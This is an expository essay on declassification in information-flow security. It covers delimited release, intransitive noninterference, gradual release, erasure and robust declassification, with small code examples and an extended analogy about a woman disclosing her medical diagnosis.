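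Suppose Ana tells a colleague whether she takes tablets, a neighbour whether she must avoid alcohol, and a running partner whether she needs surgery. Each answer fits four of the eight illnesses, so each listener learns 1 bit. Each combination of the three answers fits only one illness, so any two listeners who share their answers can narrow the list to two, and all three together can identify her diagnosis. This can happen without anyone asking a clever question, even if Ana follows a rule of telling each person only one small thing.

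Delimited release doesn't prevent this. If each listener has a separate label, the definition also applies to an observer who sees everything the three see, but it permits all three hatches for that observer. It therefore guarantees only that the group learns no more than the three answers together reveal, which here is everything.

Ana can protect herself in two ways. The first is to tell everyone the same thing, as when every receipt shows the same last four digits. If the colleague, the neighbour and the running partner all learn only that she takes tablets, they still have four possibilities however much they talk to each other. But this would stop her from confiding more in a close friend. The second way is to nest her disclosures, so that her employer learns that she has G or H and her friend learns that she has G. Everything the employer knows follows from what the friend knows, so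 together they know no more than the friend does alone. People already do this when they give acquaintances a vaguer version of what they tell their friends. The danger comes from giving different people different details that they can combine, even if each detail is harmless alone.

### One salary in an average

Delimited release was designed partly for statistics. In Sabelfeld and Myers's example, a program publishes the average of a list of secret salaries, with the average as its escape hatch. If two employees swapped salaries, the published average would not change. An attacker could first overwrite every salary in the list with one employee's salary. The program would then compute the average as before, but the result would be that employee's salary.

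The definition catches this because it compares the average of the original salaries. Suppose two employees earn 2 and 3 thousand in one state and 3 and 2 thousand in the other. The true average is 2.5 thousand in both, so the results should match, but the rigged program publishes 2 thousand in one and 3 thousand in the other. Sabelfeld and Myers enforce the rule with a simple check that forbids a program from changing any variable before declassifying an expression that uses it. The check is stricter than necessary, since it also rejects a program that replaces a secret with its parity and then releases the result.

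The check does not help when the other inputs are known from the start. If Ana's manager announces that the four people on her team took an average of 5 sick days, and the other three took 1, 2 and 3 days, they can compare figures and work out that Ana took 14. The definition permits this disclosure because two states with the same average and the same three other figures must have the same figure for Ana. Successive averages can expose her figure even if her colleagues don't compare theirs. If five people averaged 4 days before Ana joined and six averaged 6 days afterwards, she took 16. How much Ana reveals by contributing to a total depends on what others know about the rest of it, which she usually cannot check.

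One remedy is to randomise each answer. Naumann's main example is randomised response, a survey method for sensitive yes-or-no questions. Ana flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. Someone who initially thought "yes" and "no" equally likely and hears "yes" should now think there is a 75% chance that her true answer is "yes", a gain of about 0.19 bits of information. Both true answers remain possible, so a policy that considers only which answers are possible would count no loss. Naumann's policy permits the release of her true answer only if the first flip lands heads. He notes that security also depends on the coins being random, which the policy does not guarantee.

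This protection also weakens with repetition. When a second survey asks Ana the same question, she might flip new coins and answer "yes" again. Anyone who sees both answers should then raise the chance that her true answer is "yes" from 75% to 90%. If she repeats her first answer without flipping, the chance stays at 75%.

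## Where and when a release may happen

A limit on content leaves open how the content gets out. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate this with a program in which `h` is secret and `l` is public:

```
if true then l := h * h
        else l := declassify(h * h)
```

The unmarked line releases the square of `h`, but delimited release accepts the program because it treats the mark as permission even though the marked line never runs. Similarly, a policy that lets Ana's employer learn whether she is fit for night work covers both the doctor's note and a clinic receptionist mentioning the fact at a party. If Ana objects to the receptionist's disclosure, she needs a policy that restricts where the release may happen.

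A policy can restrict where a release happens in two ways. Level locality limits which labels information may pass between, and code locality limits where in a program it may be released. Ana follows a level locality rule if news of her diagnosis reaches others only through her doctor, and a code locality rule if she speaks of it only in the consulting room.

### Through an intermediary

The standard example of level locality has three levels: secret, declassifier and public. Information may pass from secret to declassifier and from declassifier to public, but not directly from secret to public. An ordinary ordering of labels cannot express this because permission to flow is transitive, meaning that if information may flow from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, it may also flow from *x* to *z*. Intransitive noninterference is the guarantee for policies that lack this property. Rushby (1992),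 in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, treats such policies as a formal basis for assured pipelines, where data must pass through certain stages, such as a filter, before leaving.

Defining the guarantee took several attempts. Suppose Ana may influence her doctor and the doctor may influence Ana's employer, but Ana's diagnosis may reach the employer only through the doctor. Goguen and Meseguer's original test deletes the actions of everyone who may not influence the employer directly, including everything Ana told the doctor. The doctor's note would then have to read the same whatever Ana had said, so the test forbids the release that the policy was meant to allow.

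Haigh and Young proposed a repair in 1987, which van der Meyden (2007), in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, sets beside later ones. Their test keeps an action if it could belong to a permitted chain of effects that ends with the observer. Consider three events in order:

1. Ana tells the doctor the name of her illness.
2. The doctor writes to the employer.
3. Ana tells the doctor her test results.

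For the employer, the test keeps the first two events and deletes the third. What the employer sees may depend on the name of the illness, but not on the patient's test results until the doctor acts again.

Van der Meyden argues that this repair still allows flows that violate the policy's informal meaning. Suppose Ana tells her doctor about her illness, her sister tells a lawyer about a debt, and the doctor and the lawyer both write to the same insurer. Haigh and Young's test keeps all four actions in their original order. It therefore allows the insurer to learn which sister spoke first, perhaps from a shared appointment log, although neither the doctor nor the lawyer knows.

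His alternatives limit what an intermediary can pass on, either to what it was allowed to know or, more strictly, to what it has observed. Suppose Ana smokes and is allowed to tell her doctor, but never has. Under the looser version, once the doctor has written to her employer, the employer is permitted to learn that she smokes, because the doctor was allowed to know. Under the stricter version, the letter permits the employer to learn only what the doctor had observed. The stricter version is closer to what people mean by communicating through a doctor.

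Neither version restricts how much of the doctor's knowledge goes into the letter, so Ana has to rely on the doctor's discretion.

### At a marked point

*Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference* (Mantel and Sands, 2004) combines the two kinds of "where" for programs. It keeps the ordinary ordering of labels and adds a list of exceptions, each allowing a release from one level to another. Only marked assignments in the program may use the exceptions. A marked release from level *a* to level *b* may reveal only what is visible at *a*, and only to observers who may read *b*. After every step, two runs are compared afresh from any two memories that look alike to the observer, so an earlier release does not justify a later one.

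Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, revised this condition. For a step to reveal more than the ordinary ordering allows, it must meet these requirements:

- The step is a marked declassification.
- For every level that contributes to the released value, the policy allows a flow from that level to the destination.
- The observer may read the destination, and the two runs differ in something visible at one of the contributing levels.

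The second requirement matters when a release mixes several people's secrets. A family history that combines Ana's diagnosis with her sister's may go to an insurer only if the policy allows the release of both women's information.

The 2004 condition also required each marked step in one run to match an identically marked step in the other. A program with two harmless, identical branches could fail because the programmer had marked only one of them. Mantel and Reinhard removed this requirement, so marking another assignment never makes a secure program insecure.

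The consulting room works like a marked point in Ana's rule. She may tell the doctor anything there, but saying the same things in the corridor would break the rule, as would leaving a letter open on the waiting-room table. If the doctor asks about her marriage, only a limit on content would restrict what she may answer.

### Not before

Sabelfeld and Sands divide policies about when a release may happen into three kinds. Under the first kind, a release can happen only after a certain amount of computation. For example, Volpano and Smith guarantee that an attacker cannot learn a whole secret in time polynomial in its length. This guarantee is about how the attacker's time grows with the secret's length, so it does not protect every particular secret. At a billion guesses a second, a machine can try every password of eight lower-case letters in about three and a half minutes, but sixteen letters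 would take it about 1.4 million years. The guarantee also covers only the whole secret, so an attacker might learn half of it much sooner.

The second kind makes a release improbable. Under one such definition, a system is secure if the chance that an attacker can distinguish two values of the secret stays below a small constant. Sabelfeld and Sands say this is "arguably" a policy about time, because it means secrets come out rarely. But the chance of a release grows with repetition. If Ana has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting her diagnosis slip in any one conversation, she has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 conversations.

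The third kind ties the release to another event. A shop may release a software key after it has confirmed the payment. The computer scientists Stephen Chong and Andrew Myers write such policies as a chain of levels and conditions:

> *ℓ*₀ —*c*₁→ *ℓ*₁ —*c*₂→ *ℓ*₂ … —*c*ₖ→ *ℓ*ₖ

The information starts at level *ℓ*₀. A program may later declassify it to *ℓ*₁ if condition *c*₁ holds at that moment, then to *ℓ*₂ if *c*₂ holds, and so on. The key has the policy "shop —paid→ customer". Ana's diagnosis might have this one:

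> Ana —parents know→ friend —form signed→ employer

Ordinary noninterference applies until Chong and Myers's condition holds. The condition applies at the point of release, so a colleague who signs halfway through a run could learn the diagnosis as soon as the signature arrives. The conditional escape hatch `declassify(diagnosis * signed)` instead uses the value of `signed` at the start of the run, so the same colleague would get nothing.

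Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Security Definitions for Higher-Order Where Declassification*, use locks for the same purpose. In their example, a conference wants to publish its accepted papers only after the committee has finished deciding. Each paper's policy lets the public read it if the lock `published` is open, and the program opens the lock only after checking that the publication date has passed. In their language, an opened lock closes again at the end of a fixed block of code. They therefore class their policies as "where", although the date check concerns time. If any part of a program could open or close the locks as it ran, the policy would be about "when".

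A condition such as "the customer has paid" has to be true only at the moment of release. If the customer's bank reverses the payment the next day, the customer still has the key that was released.

### What the observer knows at each step

Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, state a guarantee for the whole course of a run. Their observer sees every change to a public variable as it happens, and sees the program end. The observer's knowledge after each event is again the set of secrets that are still possible. Some events are releases, because a marked declassification caused them. Writing *K*ᵢ for the set after event *i*, the condition is:

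> if event *i* is not a release, then *K*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose Ana's employer begins the week considering all eight illnesses possible. The "unfit" note on Tuesday reduces them to G and H. When Ana leaves work early on Wednesday, the condition requires that the employer still consider both possible. If only people with G have treatment on Wednesdays, her leaving breaks the condition, because it rules out H without being a release.

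A program without declassifications satisfies gradual release exactly when it satisfies noninterference. The condition also covers what an observer can infer from the absence of a release. For example, it rejects `if h then l := declassify(h1)`, because an observer who sees the program end without a release learns that `h` is zero. A programmer can fix this by first declassifying whether `h` is zero.

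The three programs below show how the condition differs from a limit on content (delimited release) and from Mantel and Reinhard's limit on marked steps. Variables beginning with `h` are secret.

| Program | Limit on content | Limit on marked steps | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h1 := 0; l := declassify(h1 + h2)` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `l := declassify(h); l := h` | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
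| `h1 := h2; h2 := 0; l1 := declassify(h2); h2 := h1; l2 := h2` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The first program rigs a sum much as the dishonest program rigged the salary average, and only the limit on content catches this. The second releases a secret and then copies it again without a mark. Mantel and Reinhard's condition treats the copy as a new leak because it restarts the comparison after each step. This makes sense if parts of a program run at once, since another part might have put a new secret into `h` in the meantime. Gradual release accepts the copy because the observer learns nothing from it. By that standard, Ana may repeat to her friend anywhere on Wednesday what she told her on Tuesday.

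The third program stores the secret `h2` in `h1`, declassifies a zero, and then restores the secret and publishes it without declassifying it. The limit on content accepts this because `declassify(h2)` appears in the program and refers to the original value of `h2`. Gradual release rejects it because the observer learns the secret at the last assignment, which is not a release. Askarov and Sabelfeld suggest adding a content limit to each release event, which would also reject the first program.

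They also use the condition to explain encryption. In their model, declassifying a value is the same as encrypting it with a new key and immediately releasing the key. A film distributor can separate these steps by sending out the large encrypted file weeks early and the short key on release day. The audience's knowledge of the film grows when the key arrives. Ana could similarly give her friend a locked box containing a letter about her illness and keep the key until she is ready.

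### Withdrawal

Suppose Ana tells her friend on Tuesday that she has illness G, then withdraws her permission on Friday. Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that a new observation never adds anything to the observer's set of possible secrets. The friend's set already contains only G, so nothing Ana does on Friday can put the other seven illnesses back in it. A denial could help only if the friend had allowed on Tuesday that Ana might be mistaken or lying, in which case the set had never shrunk to G alone.

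In terms of gradual release, withdrawal means that no release events happen after Friday. The friend's set must then stay as it was on Friday, so she should learn nothing more about the secrets Ana already had. Any test results Ana has not yet disclosed remain protected. So does anything that changes later, such as whether the treatment has worked, because knowing the facts on Tuesday doesn't tell the friend what will be true next month.

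Besides stopping new releases, some systems can erase information or make it less accessible. *Language-Based Information Erasure* (Chong and Myers, 2005) adds policies that require this. In the simplest form, data at level *a* must move to a stricter level *b* as soon as a condition *c* holds. A shop's policy for a card number might be that the payment system may read it until the payment is complete, and nobody may read it afterwards. *End-to-end enforcement of erasure and declassification* (Chong and Myers, 2008) treats erasure as strengthening the confidentiality of information and declassification as weakening it.

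Hunt and Sands (2008) explain why erasure makes sense only for systems that interact with others while they run. The shop needs the card number because it must send it to the bank and wait for the answer. If it had no one to deal with in the meantime, it could do without the number and would have nothing to erase. A much simplified program shows the difficulty:

```
card := input;
send card to the bank;
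log  := last four digits of card;
card := 0
```

The last line overwrites the card number, but the log still contains four digits of it. Comparing two runs reveals this, because card numbers that end differently leave different memory after the last line. Del Tedesco, Hunt and Sands, in *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies*, use the term logical erasure for the requirement that the remaining memory not depend on the erased data. They distinguish it from physical erasure, such as overwriting a disk until no magnetic trace remains. Their policies can also state how much information a system may keep, so a shop could be allowed to keep only the four digits.

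*Cryptographic Enforcement of Language-Based Information Erasure*, by Askarov, Moore and colleagues, defines erasure as a guarantee that an attacker who observes the system after the data should have been erased can deduce nothing about it. The two practical obstacles it names are finding all the data that needs erasing and reliably deleting large amounts of it from storage services that may not be trustworthy. Encryption makes deletion easier, because a system that has stored only encrypted copies can delete the key instead. Similarly, if Ana changes her mind before handing over the key to her locked box, she can destroy the key, and her friend won't be able to get the information inside.

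If Ana withdraws her consent for the clinic to keep her file, erasing it can protect her from a nurse who joins in June or a burglar who comes in July, but not from the doctor who read it in May and remembers what it said.

The friend is in the doctor's position, but she could also pass the news on to others. On Friday Ana can ask her not to. Software can enforce a rule like this on a program that holds a copy by blocking every flow from the copy to the outside. Ana has to depend on a promise, which even a sincere friend cannot keep perfectly. To hide the diagnosis completely, the friend would have to behave towards everyone else as if she had never heard it, which is the noninterference that Ana could not manage herself.

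Real friends forget, unlike the observer in the model. If Ana's friend has forgotten the name of the illness, rereading Tuesday's messages would reveal it again. Gradual release treats the rereading as harmless because it assumes that the friend still knows the name. Asking a friend to delete messages is therefore more useful than the model implies.

Withdrawal doesn't change the status of the original release. Tuesday's conversation was an authorised downgrade under Ana's rule at the time, and her friend did nothing wrong by listening. If the friend tells a colleague on Saturday, that is a separate release, and Friday's rule applies to it. A policy can let Ana change her mind at any time, but it should not imply that she can take back what she has already told someone. The conditions that protect her most are those that must hold before she speaks, such as telling her parents first or waiting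 a week to see whether she still wants to speak.

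## Why a list of exceptions fails: tests for release policies

Limits on content, place and time each restrict a release in some way. The naive release policy described by Sabelfeld and Sands has none of these limits. A program *C* satisfies it when, for all public-equivalent starting states *s* and *t*:

> the runs of *C* from *s* and *t* look the same to the public, or at least one of them executes a declassification.

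This is the exception view in exact form. In the program below, as before, names beginning with `h` are secret and names beginning with `l` are public:

```
l1 := declassify(0);
l2 := h
```

The first line releases a constant, which reveals nothing. Because every run executes that line, naive release exempts every pair of runs and accepts the program, even though the second line publishes the secret. Naive release would reject the second line on its own.

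The rule has the same form as a condition in *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017), a paper on machine-checked proofs about pairs of runs, so it is less far-fetched than it looks. In that paper, the program state includes a true-or-false value named `release`, and the condition holds whenever either run ends with that value set to true.

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for testing any definition of secure release, and add a rule about attacks that follow a legitimate release. They offer the principles as sanity checks and do not claim that every sound policy must satisfy them all. But failing one may point to a vulnerability, so the policy's designer should be able to explain why the principle can be relaxed.

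### Semantic consistency

If two pieces of code contain no declassification and always do the same thing, swapping one for the other should not change whether a program is secure. Admissibility, a policy by Mads Dam and Pablo Giambiagi for programs that carry out security protocols, breaks this principle. It can require a program to release a secret *h* only through a particular function *f*. If *f* returns its input unchanged, a program that outputs *f*(*h*) behaves identically to one that outputs *h*, but admissibility accepts only the first.

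Rules for people can fail in the same way. Suppose the clinic may give Ana's employer the code for her illness but not its name. If the illness is named G and its code is also "G", a secretary obeys the rule by writing the code and breaks it by writing the name, but the employer receives the same text either way.

Rules about form are easy to apply. No algorithm can always work out from a program's text what the program will do, so an automatic check has to judge partly by form. Sabelfeld and Sands conclude that a definition cannot fully satisfy semantic consistency if it requires programs to pass such a check. A clinic faces the same trade-off, since its staff can follow "never name a patient's illness" more reliably than "never say anything from which someone could infer a patient's illness".

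Whether two pieces of code do the same thing also depends on the observer. Compare these two lines:

```
if h then skip   else skip
if h then l := l else skip
```

Neither line changes the value of `l`, so an observer who sees only final values cannot tell them apart. Robust declassification, a condition on who influences a release, assumes an observer who sees each assignment to a public variable, so it accepts the first line and rejects the second. Similarly, if Ana opens and closes the drawer that holds the clinic's letter, an employer who sees only her finished work notices nothing, but a colleague at the next desk might.

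### Conservativity

A program without declassifications should be secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. The program `if h > h then l := 0` satisfies noninterference because no number is greater than itself, so the assignment never runs. But Chong and Myers's definition of security for releases that depend on a condition rejects it, because the definition covers only programs that pass a type check, and the check rejects any public assignment that depends on a secret test.

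Definitions of security for software can easily meet conservativity, as naive release does, but for people it is the hardest principle to accept. If Ana has given nobody permission to learn anything, conservativity requires her to satisfy noninterference, so her tired face is a violation. Critch's measure of exfiltration fails the principle because it gives her tired face 0 bits even when she has permitted no release.

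This failure is understandable, because nobody could meet the stricter standard. But a weaker standard needs its own justification. If the rule excuses whatever Ana's face reveals, it also excuses what a stranger learns by studying her face for an hour.

### Monotonicity of release

Adding a declassification to a secure program should not make it insecure. Each declassification permits something, so it can only reduce the number of flows that count as violations. Mantel and Sands's 2004 condition breaks this principle. In the next program, square brackets mark a declassification:

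```
if h = 42 then [l := l] else l := l
```

The program is secure without the brackets, but the 2004 condition rejects it with them because it treats declassifications as visible to an observer, who could then learn whether `h` is 42. The repair by Mantel and Reinhard, which ignores marks on steps that reveal nothing, accepts the bracketed program.

The repair suits software, where a mark in the code is normally invisible to anyone watching the program run. Between people, the mark is often the most visible part of the release. If Ana's doctor asks her, in front of her employer, whether he may discuss her illness, the employer learns that she has one before she answers. Asking "Can I tell you something in confidence?" reveals that there is something to tell. The original assumption is therefore closer to ordinary life than the repaired one.

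A refusal can reveal as much as an answer. Suppose Ana's employer asks her and seven colleagues, who each have a different one of the eight illnesses, to let the clinic disclose whether they can work nights. Two of the eight cannot, so before anyone answers the employer gives each person a 25% chance of being unfit. The effect of a refusal depends on what the fit employees do:

| Who refuses | Chance that a person who refuses is unfit |
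|---|---|
| Only the two unfit employees | 100% |
| The two unfit employees and three of the six fit ones | 40% |
| All eight | 25% |

Ana's refusal protects her fully only if everyone with nothing to hide refuses too. Otherwise, she could treat the refusal as a release of information and decide in advance whether she accepts what it reveals, much as a programmer declassifies a test before making a release that depends on it.

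Ana would have been safer if the clinic could not disclose her fitness at all, even with her permission. The employer would have had no reason to ask, and the chance would have stayed at 25%. So a new permission can make a person less safe even if she never uses it. This is a reason to have some rules that nobody can waive. A secret ballot protects voters this way. They get no proof of how they voted, so nobody can demand to see it or draw conclusions from a refusal to show it.

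This example is consistent with monotonicity, which compares a program with the same program plus a mark, because the employer's request also adds a question and an answer. But it shows how little the principle guarantees. Sabelfeld and Sands put "secure" in quotation marks when they write that more declassifications make a program more secure, since the guarantee weakens at the same time. Under a policy that permits everything, no program can leak, because nothing counts as a leak. Similarly, a permission can't turn Ana's acceptable conduct into a violation, but it can still leave her worse off.

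Mantel and Reinhard found that monotonicity also conflicts with another useful property, compositionality, by which secure parts always form a secure whole. Suppose a policy permits the release of the sum `h1 + h2`. Consider two short programs:

```
h1 := 0
l := declassify(h1 + h2)
```

Suppose a policy permits the release of `h1 + h2`. The program `h1 := 0` reveals nothing, and a program that publishes the sum does exactly what the policy permits. Run in that order, they publish `h2`. A definition that accepts each program but rejects the sequence is not compositional. A definition could stay compositional by rejecting `h1 := 0` only under policies that permit the release of the sum, but then adding a permission makes a harmless program count as insecure. Mantel and Reinhard wrote one definition of each kind and regard neither as superior.

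Similarly, a colleague's sick days don't affect Ana's privacy until the two of them tell their manager their combined total.

### Non-occlusion and bundled consent

A declassification should not mask another leak. Naive release fails this test completely, as the program with the harmless constant shows. Delimited release fails it more narrowly, through marked lines that never run.

Bundled consent creates the same problem for people. To get treatment, Ana signs a clinic's form, which on page nine also lets the clinic send her records to an insurer if it transfers her abroad. The clinic never transfers her, but it sends the records anyway and cites her signature. The program that delimited release wrongly accepts has the same flaw, because it justifies a release with a clause for a situation that never arose. A clinic that treats the signature as consent to anything it does with her file is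 applying naive release.

Separate signatures for treatment, insurance and research would expose such releases, because permission for one would no longer cover the others. Separate signatures would not help if the clinic refused to treat anyone who declined to sign all three. Every release would then have its own permission, so nothing would be masked. The problem would be the pressure on Ana to sign, which none of these principles addresses.

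Permitted releases can also hide a leak in the choice between them. Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld (2020), in *VERONICA*, a method for proving that programs with several simultaneous parts keep their secrets, describe a case in which anyone may learn a person's day and month of birth but not the year:

```
if birth_year > 2000 then release birth_day
                     else release birth_month
```

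Each branch releases something the policy permits, but an observer who can tell which item arrived also learns whether the person was born after 2000. The definition in *VERONICA* builds on gradual release, which lets an observer's knowledge grow only at marked releases. Schoepe and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the definition meets every principle except this one if the policy checks only the released value. They also show that the definition can limit the content of releases in programs that never branch on a secret the policy protects.

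Ana might be willing to tell her friend both the name of her consultant and the date of her next appointment. If she mentions the appointment only after a bad test result and the consultant only after a good one, the friend can work out the result. Ana can prevent this by deciding which to mention before she opens the letter from the laboratory.

The timing of a permitted release can also give away a secret. Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, study leaks that come from whether a program keeps running. Suppose a program may release `m` but not `h`:

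```
while h > 0 do skip;
l := declassify(m)
```

If `h` is positive, the loop never ends and `m` never appears, so an observer who sees `m` also learns that `h` is not positive. Bay and Askarov note that, without one particular clause, their definition would accept such programs. Ana has the same problem if she has decided to tell her friend the name of her illness but cannot bring herself to phone until she gets a good test result, because her call then reveals both the name and the good result.

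Researchers can look for programs that show a definition violates non-occlusion, but they cannot formally prove that a definition satisfies it. Mantel and Reinhard explain that a proof would need an independent account of what counts as a leak, which is what the definition is supposed to supply. *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis* (2011) makes the same point about its own definition. Bay and Askarov argue informally that their definition satisfies the principle.

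### Permissions that combine

A more careful list of exceptions would specify exactly which flow each entry permits. This would remove the worst fault of naive release, but someone must still decide what happens when one entry permits a flow and another part of the policy forbids it. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) classified nine definitions for policies that change while a program runs. All nine allow a flow if any part of the policy allows it.

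In one example, Bob and Carla both let a report include the average of their salaries. Carla then withdraws her permission for anything about her salary to reach the report. Bob's permission still stands, so the program adds his salary to the report. If the average is 2,500 and Bob earns 2,000, the reader can calculate that Carla earns 3,000. Bob's permission covers the second release, even though that release reveals the salary Carla no longer wants to reveal.

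The same reasoning gives a sensible result for encryption. Suppose a program publishes an encrypted message and later publishes the key, when the policy permits releasing the key but not the message. Readers can now decrypt the message, as whoever released the key presumably intended. Broberg and colleagues conclude that no single definition suits every case. They advise designers to decide how to treat such flows, then choose a definition that matches.

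Permissions can also combine over time. In another of their examples, adapted from earlier work, a patient's data may reach the hospital's doctors during treatment. After the patient leaves, Dr Phil joins the staff and gains access to the hospital's records. The policy permitted each step when it happened, but it never allowed the patient's data to reach Dr Phil.

### Trailing attacks

Sabelfeld and Sands treat one kind of occlusion separately. Take a secure program that finishes, and append an insecure program that uses only new variables, so that the two cannot affect each other. The result should be insecure. They illustrate the danger with a password check, simplified here:

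```
l1 := declassify(guess = password);
l2 := h
```

The first line reveals whether the guess was right, as a login page must. The second publishes an unrelated secret. A looser version of Chong and Myers's definition, without its type check, accepts the whole program because it constrains a run only until the last declassification the policy lists. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest adding a final release at the end of the program so that the guarantee covers the whole run.

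A promise that expires can fail in this way. Ana's friend promises to say nothing until Ana has told her parents, and Ana and her friend are both thinking of the name of the illness. Once the parents know, the friend may feel free to repeat everything she heard that evening, including what Ana said about her marriage. Ana needs a promise that covers the marriage separately and doesn't end when her parents hear about the illness.

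### How the definitions compare

Sabelfeld and Sands check the main definitions against the four principles, but they state at least some of the results without proof. "Qualified" means that a definition passes only if we assume an unusually observant attacker, like the one who notices `l := l`.

| Definition | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
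| Naive release | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Delimited release | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Relaxed noninterference (Li and Zdancewic) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Robust declassification | Qualified | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Mantel and Sands's 2004 condition | Qualified | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Chong and Myers's definition | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

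Naive release passes the first three tests. Replacing code with equivalent code does not change what the public sees. Without declassifications, the exception never applies, so the policy is just noninterference. A program that fails has two runs that look different to the public and contain no declassification. Removing declassifications elsewhere leaves those runs unchanged, so the program still fails.

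The table does not show how serious a failure is. Naive release and delimited release have identical rows, but delimited release rejects the program that declassifies 0 and then publishes `h`. Because 0 has the same value in every state, permission to release it does not permit releasing anything else. A policy can also pass every test and still be insufficient. Robust declassification accepts a release of any size as long as an attacker cannot influence it.

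## Who controls a release: robust declassification

The obvious person to decide whether to release a secret is its owner. The decentralized label model, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov designed for programs that serve several parties, works this way. A policy in the model names an owner and the readers whom the owner allows, so the policy for Ana's diagnosis might be:

> Ana → doctor

Only Ana, or someone with authority to act for her, can add her friend to the readers. Her employer can ask for the diagnosis but gets nothing unless she agrees.

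The owner's permission is not enough, because someone else may shape what the owner releases. Suppose Ana has two letters from the clinic on her desk, in identical sealed envelopes. One says only that she is unfit for night work, and the other contains her full test results. She means to give her employer the first, but the employer's assistant, who cannot read either letter, swaps the envelopes. Ana then hands over her test results herself, with full authority to do so.

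Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, describe a similar danger in an auction program. Alice and Bob submit secret bids, and the program opens them once it has both. Alice has agreed to this, but Bob might get the program to open her bid before he submits his own, so that he always wins as cheaply as possible. He might also replace her stored bid with her credit card number, which the program would then publish with her permission.

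Robust declassification is the condition that an attacker cannot influence what a program releases or whether it releases anything. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic contrast it with access control, which stops an attacker from declassifying a secret directly but not from influencing someone else's declassification. They place robust declassification mainly on Sabelfeld and Sands's "who" dimension of declassification.

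### Two secrets and two attacks

Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 for abstract systems that move from one state to another. In a robust system, an active attacker, who can change parts of the system as well as watch it, learns no more than a passive attacker, who only watches.

In that version, untrusted code appeared only during an attack. Myers and colleagues made it a permanent part of the program. They write the trusted code with holes, marked `[•]`, and the attacker chooses the code that fills them. A passive attacker leaves the untrusted code unchanged, and an active attacker replaces it. The attacker's code may not declassify anything or change trusted data, because an attacker who could do so would not need to exploit anyone else's release.

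Write *C*[*a*] for the program *C* with the attack *a* in its holes. Leaving aside runs that never finish, *C* satisfies robust declassification when, for all starting states *s* and *t* and all attacks *a* and *a′*:

> if *C*[*a*] looks the same to the attacker from *s* and from *t*, then *C*[*a′*] looks the same to the attacker from *s* and from *t*.

Robust declassification requires that if an attacker cannot tell two secrets apart with one attack, they cannot do so with any other. Every attack therefore leaves the same groups of indistinguishable secrets, but the condition does not limit how small those groups are.

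In the lecture notes *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019), a test of ordinary correctness involves one run of a program, noninterference two, and robust declassification four. The following program shows why four are necessary. Myers and colleagues use one like it to describe a business that lets customers choose which information to buy:

```
[•];
if choice = 1 then answer := declassify(illness)
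              else answer := declassify(result)
```

Here `illness` and `result` are secret and trusted, while `choice` is public and untrusted, so the attacker's code can set it. Take two versions of Ana with the same test result but different illnesses. Eilers, Matache and Rehman (2019), in *Security-Typed Languages*, draw the four runs as a square, which here looks like this:

| Attack | Ana has illness G and a normal result | Ana has illness H and a normal result |
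|---|---|---|
| `choice := 2` | "normal" | "normal" |
| `choice := 1` | "G" | "H" |

The program fails because an attacker who picks 1 can tell the two versions of Ana apart, while one who picks 2 cannot. If only Ana could set `choice`, the two rows would be identical and the program would pass, whichever fact she chose to release.

This condition makes a release policy easier to judge. If a program is robust, its designer can check whether what it releases without interference is acceptable, and doesn't have to consider every possible attack. Ana could similarly consider what she would tell her friend if her friend weren't trying to influence her, knowing that no clever remark would make her reveal more.

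Because of the limits on attacks, this guarantee does not cover a friend who reads Ana's private messages. The friend gets the secret without Ana releasing it, so Ana also needs a lock on her phone.

### What must be trusted

Nobody can test every pair of states against every pair of attacks. Myers and colleagues instead check the text of the program, and they prove that every program which passes the check is robust. At each declassification, the check has two main requirements:

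- The data to be released must be trusted.
- The decision to release it must be trusted, so no untrusted value may affect whether the program reaches that line.

An earlier check by Zdancewic required only a trusted decision. Myers and colleagues show the gap with a program in which every variable except `w` is secret and untrusted:

```
[•];
if x then y := z else y := v;
w := declassify(y)
```

The last line always runs, so the attacker cannot influence whether a release happens. But the attacker may have influenced which secret `y` contains, as the assistant did by swapping the envelopes.

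The check also forbids holes in any part of the program that runs only for certain secret values, because the attacker's code there would create an implicit flow just by running.

The check uses only labels, so it is stricter than the condition. For example, it rejects a program that releases the same secret on both branches of an untrusted test, even though the attacker's choice of branch doesn't affect what is released.

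Chong and Myers extend the approach to systems where the parties do not agree on who the attacker is. From every party's point of view, anyone who gains the ability to read declassified information must have had no influence on the data or on the decision to release it. Alice can then be sure that Bob did not influence the opening of her bid, and Bob can be sure that Alice did not influence the opening of his.

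This rule constrains only people who learn something from the release. Ana's sister, who already knows the diagnosis, could pressure Ana into telling her employer without breaking the rule, because the sister learns nothing new and the employer applied no pressure. To prevent this, Ana's policy would have to treat the sister and the employer as one party.

### The interrogator

Suppose an interrogator has no access to Ana's records and can only ask her questions. Asking "What is your illness?" has the same effect as setting `choice` to 1, and asking "What was your test result?" has the same effect as setting it to 2. If Ana answers truthfully, the four runs are those in the table, and the conversation fails the condition.

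Answering any other question also fails the condition, because what he asks affects what she says. To satisfy it, she can either say nothing or recite a prepared statement whatever he asks. She must recite the statement even if he asks nothing, since otherwise he would control whether she released it. A prisoner of war who gives only his name, rank and number gives his questioners little control over what he reveals, but he still fails the condition if he would have stayed silent without a question.

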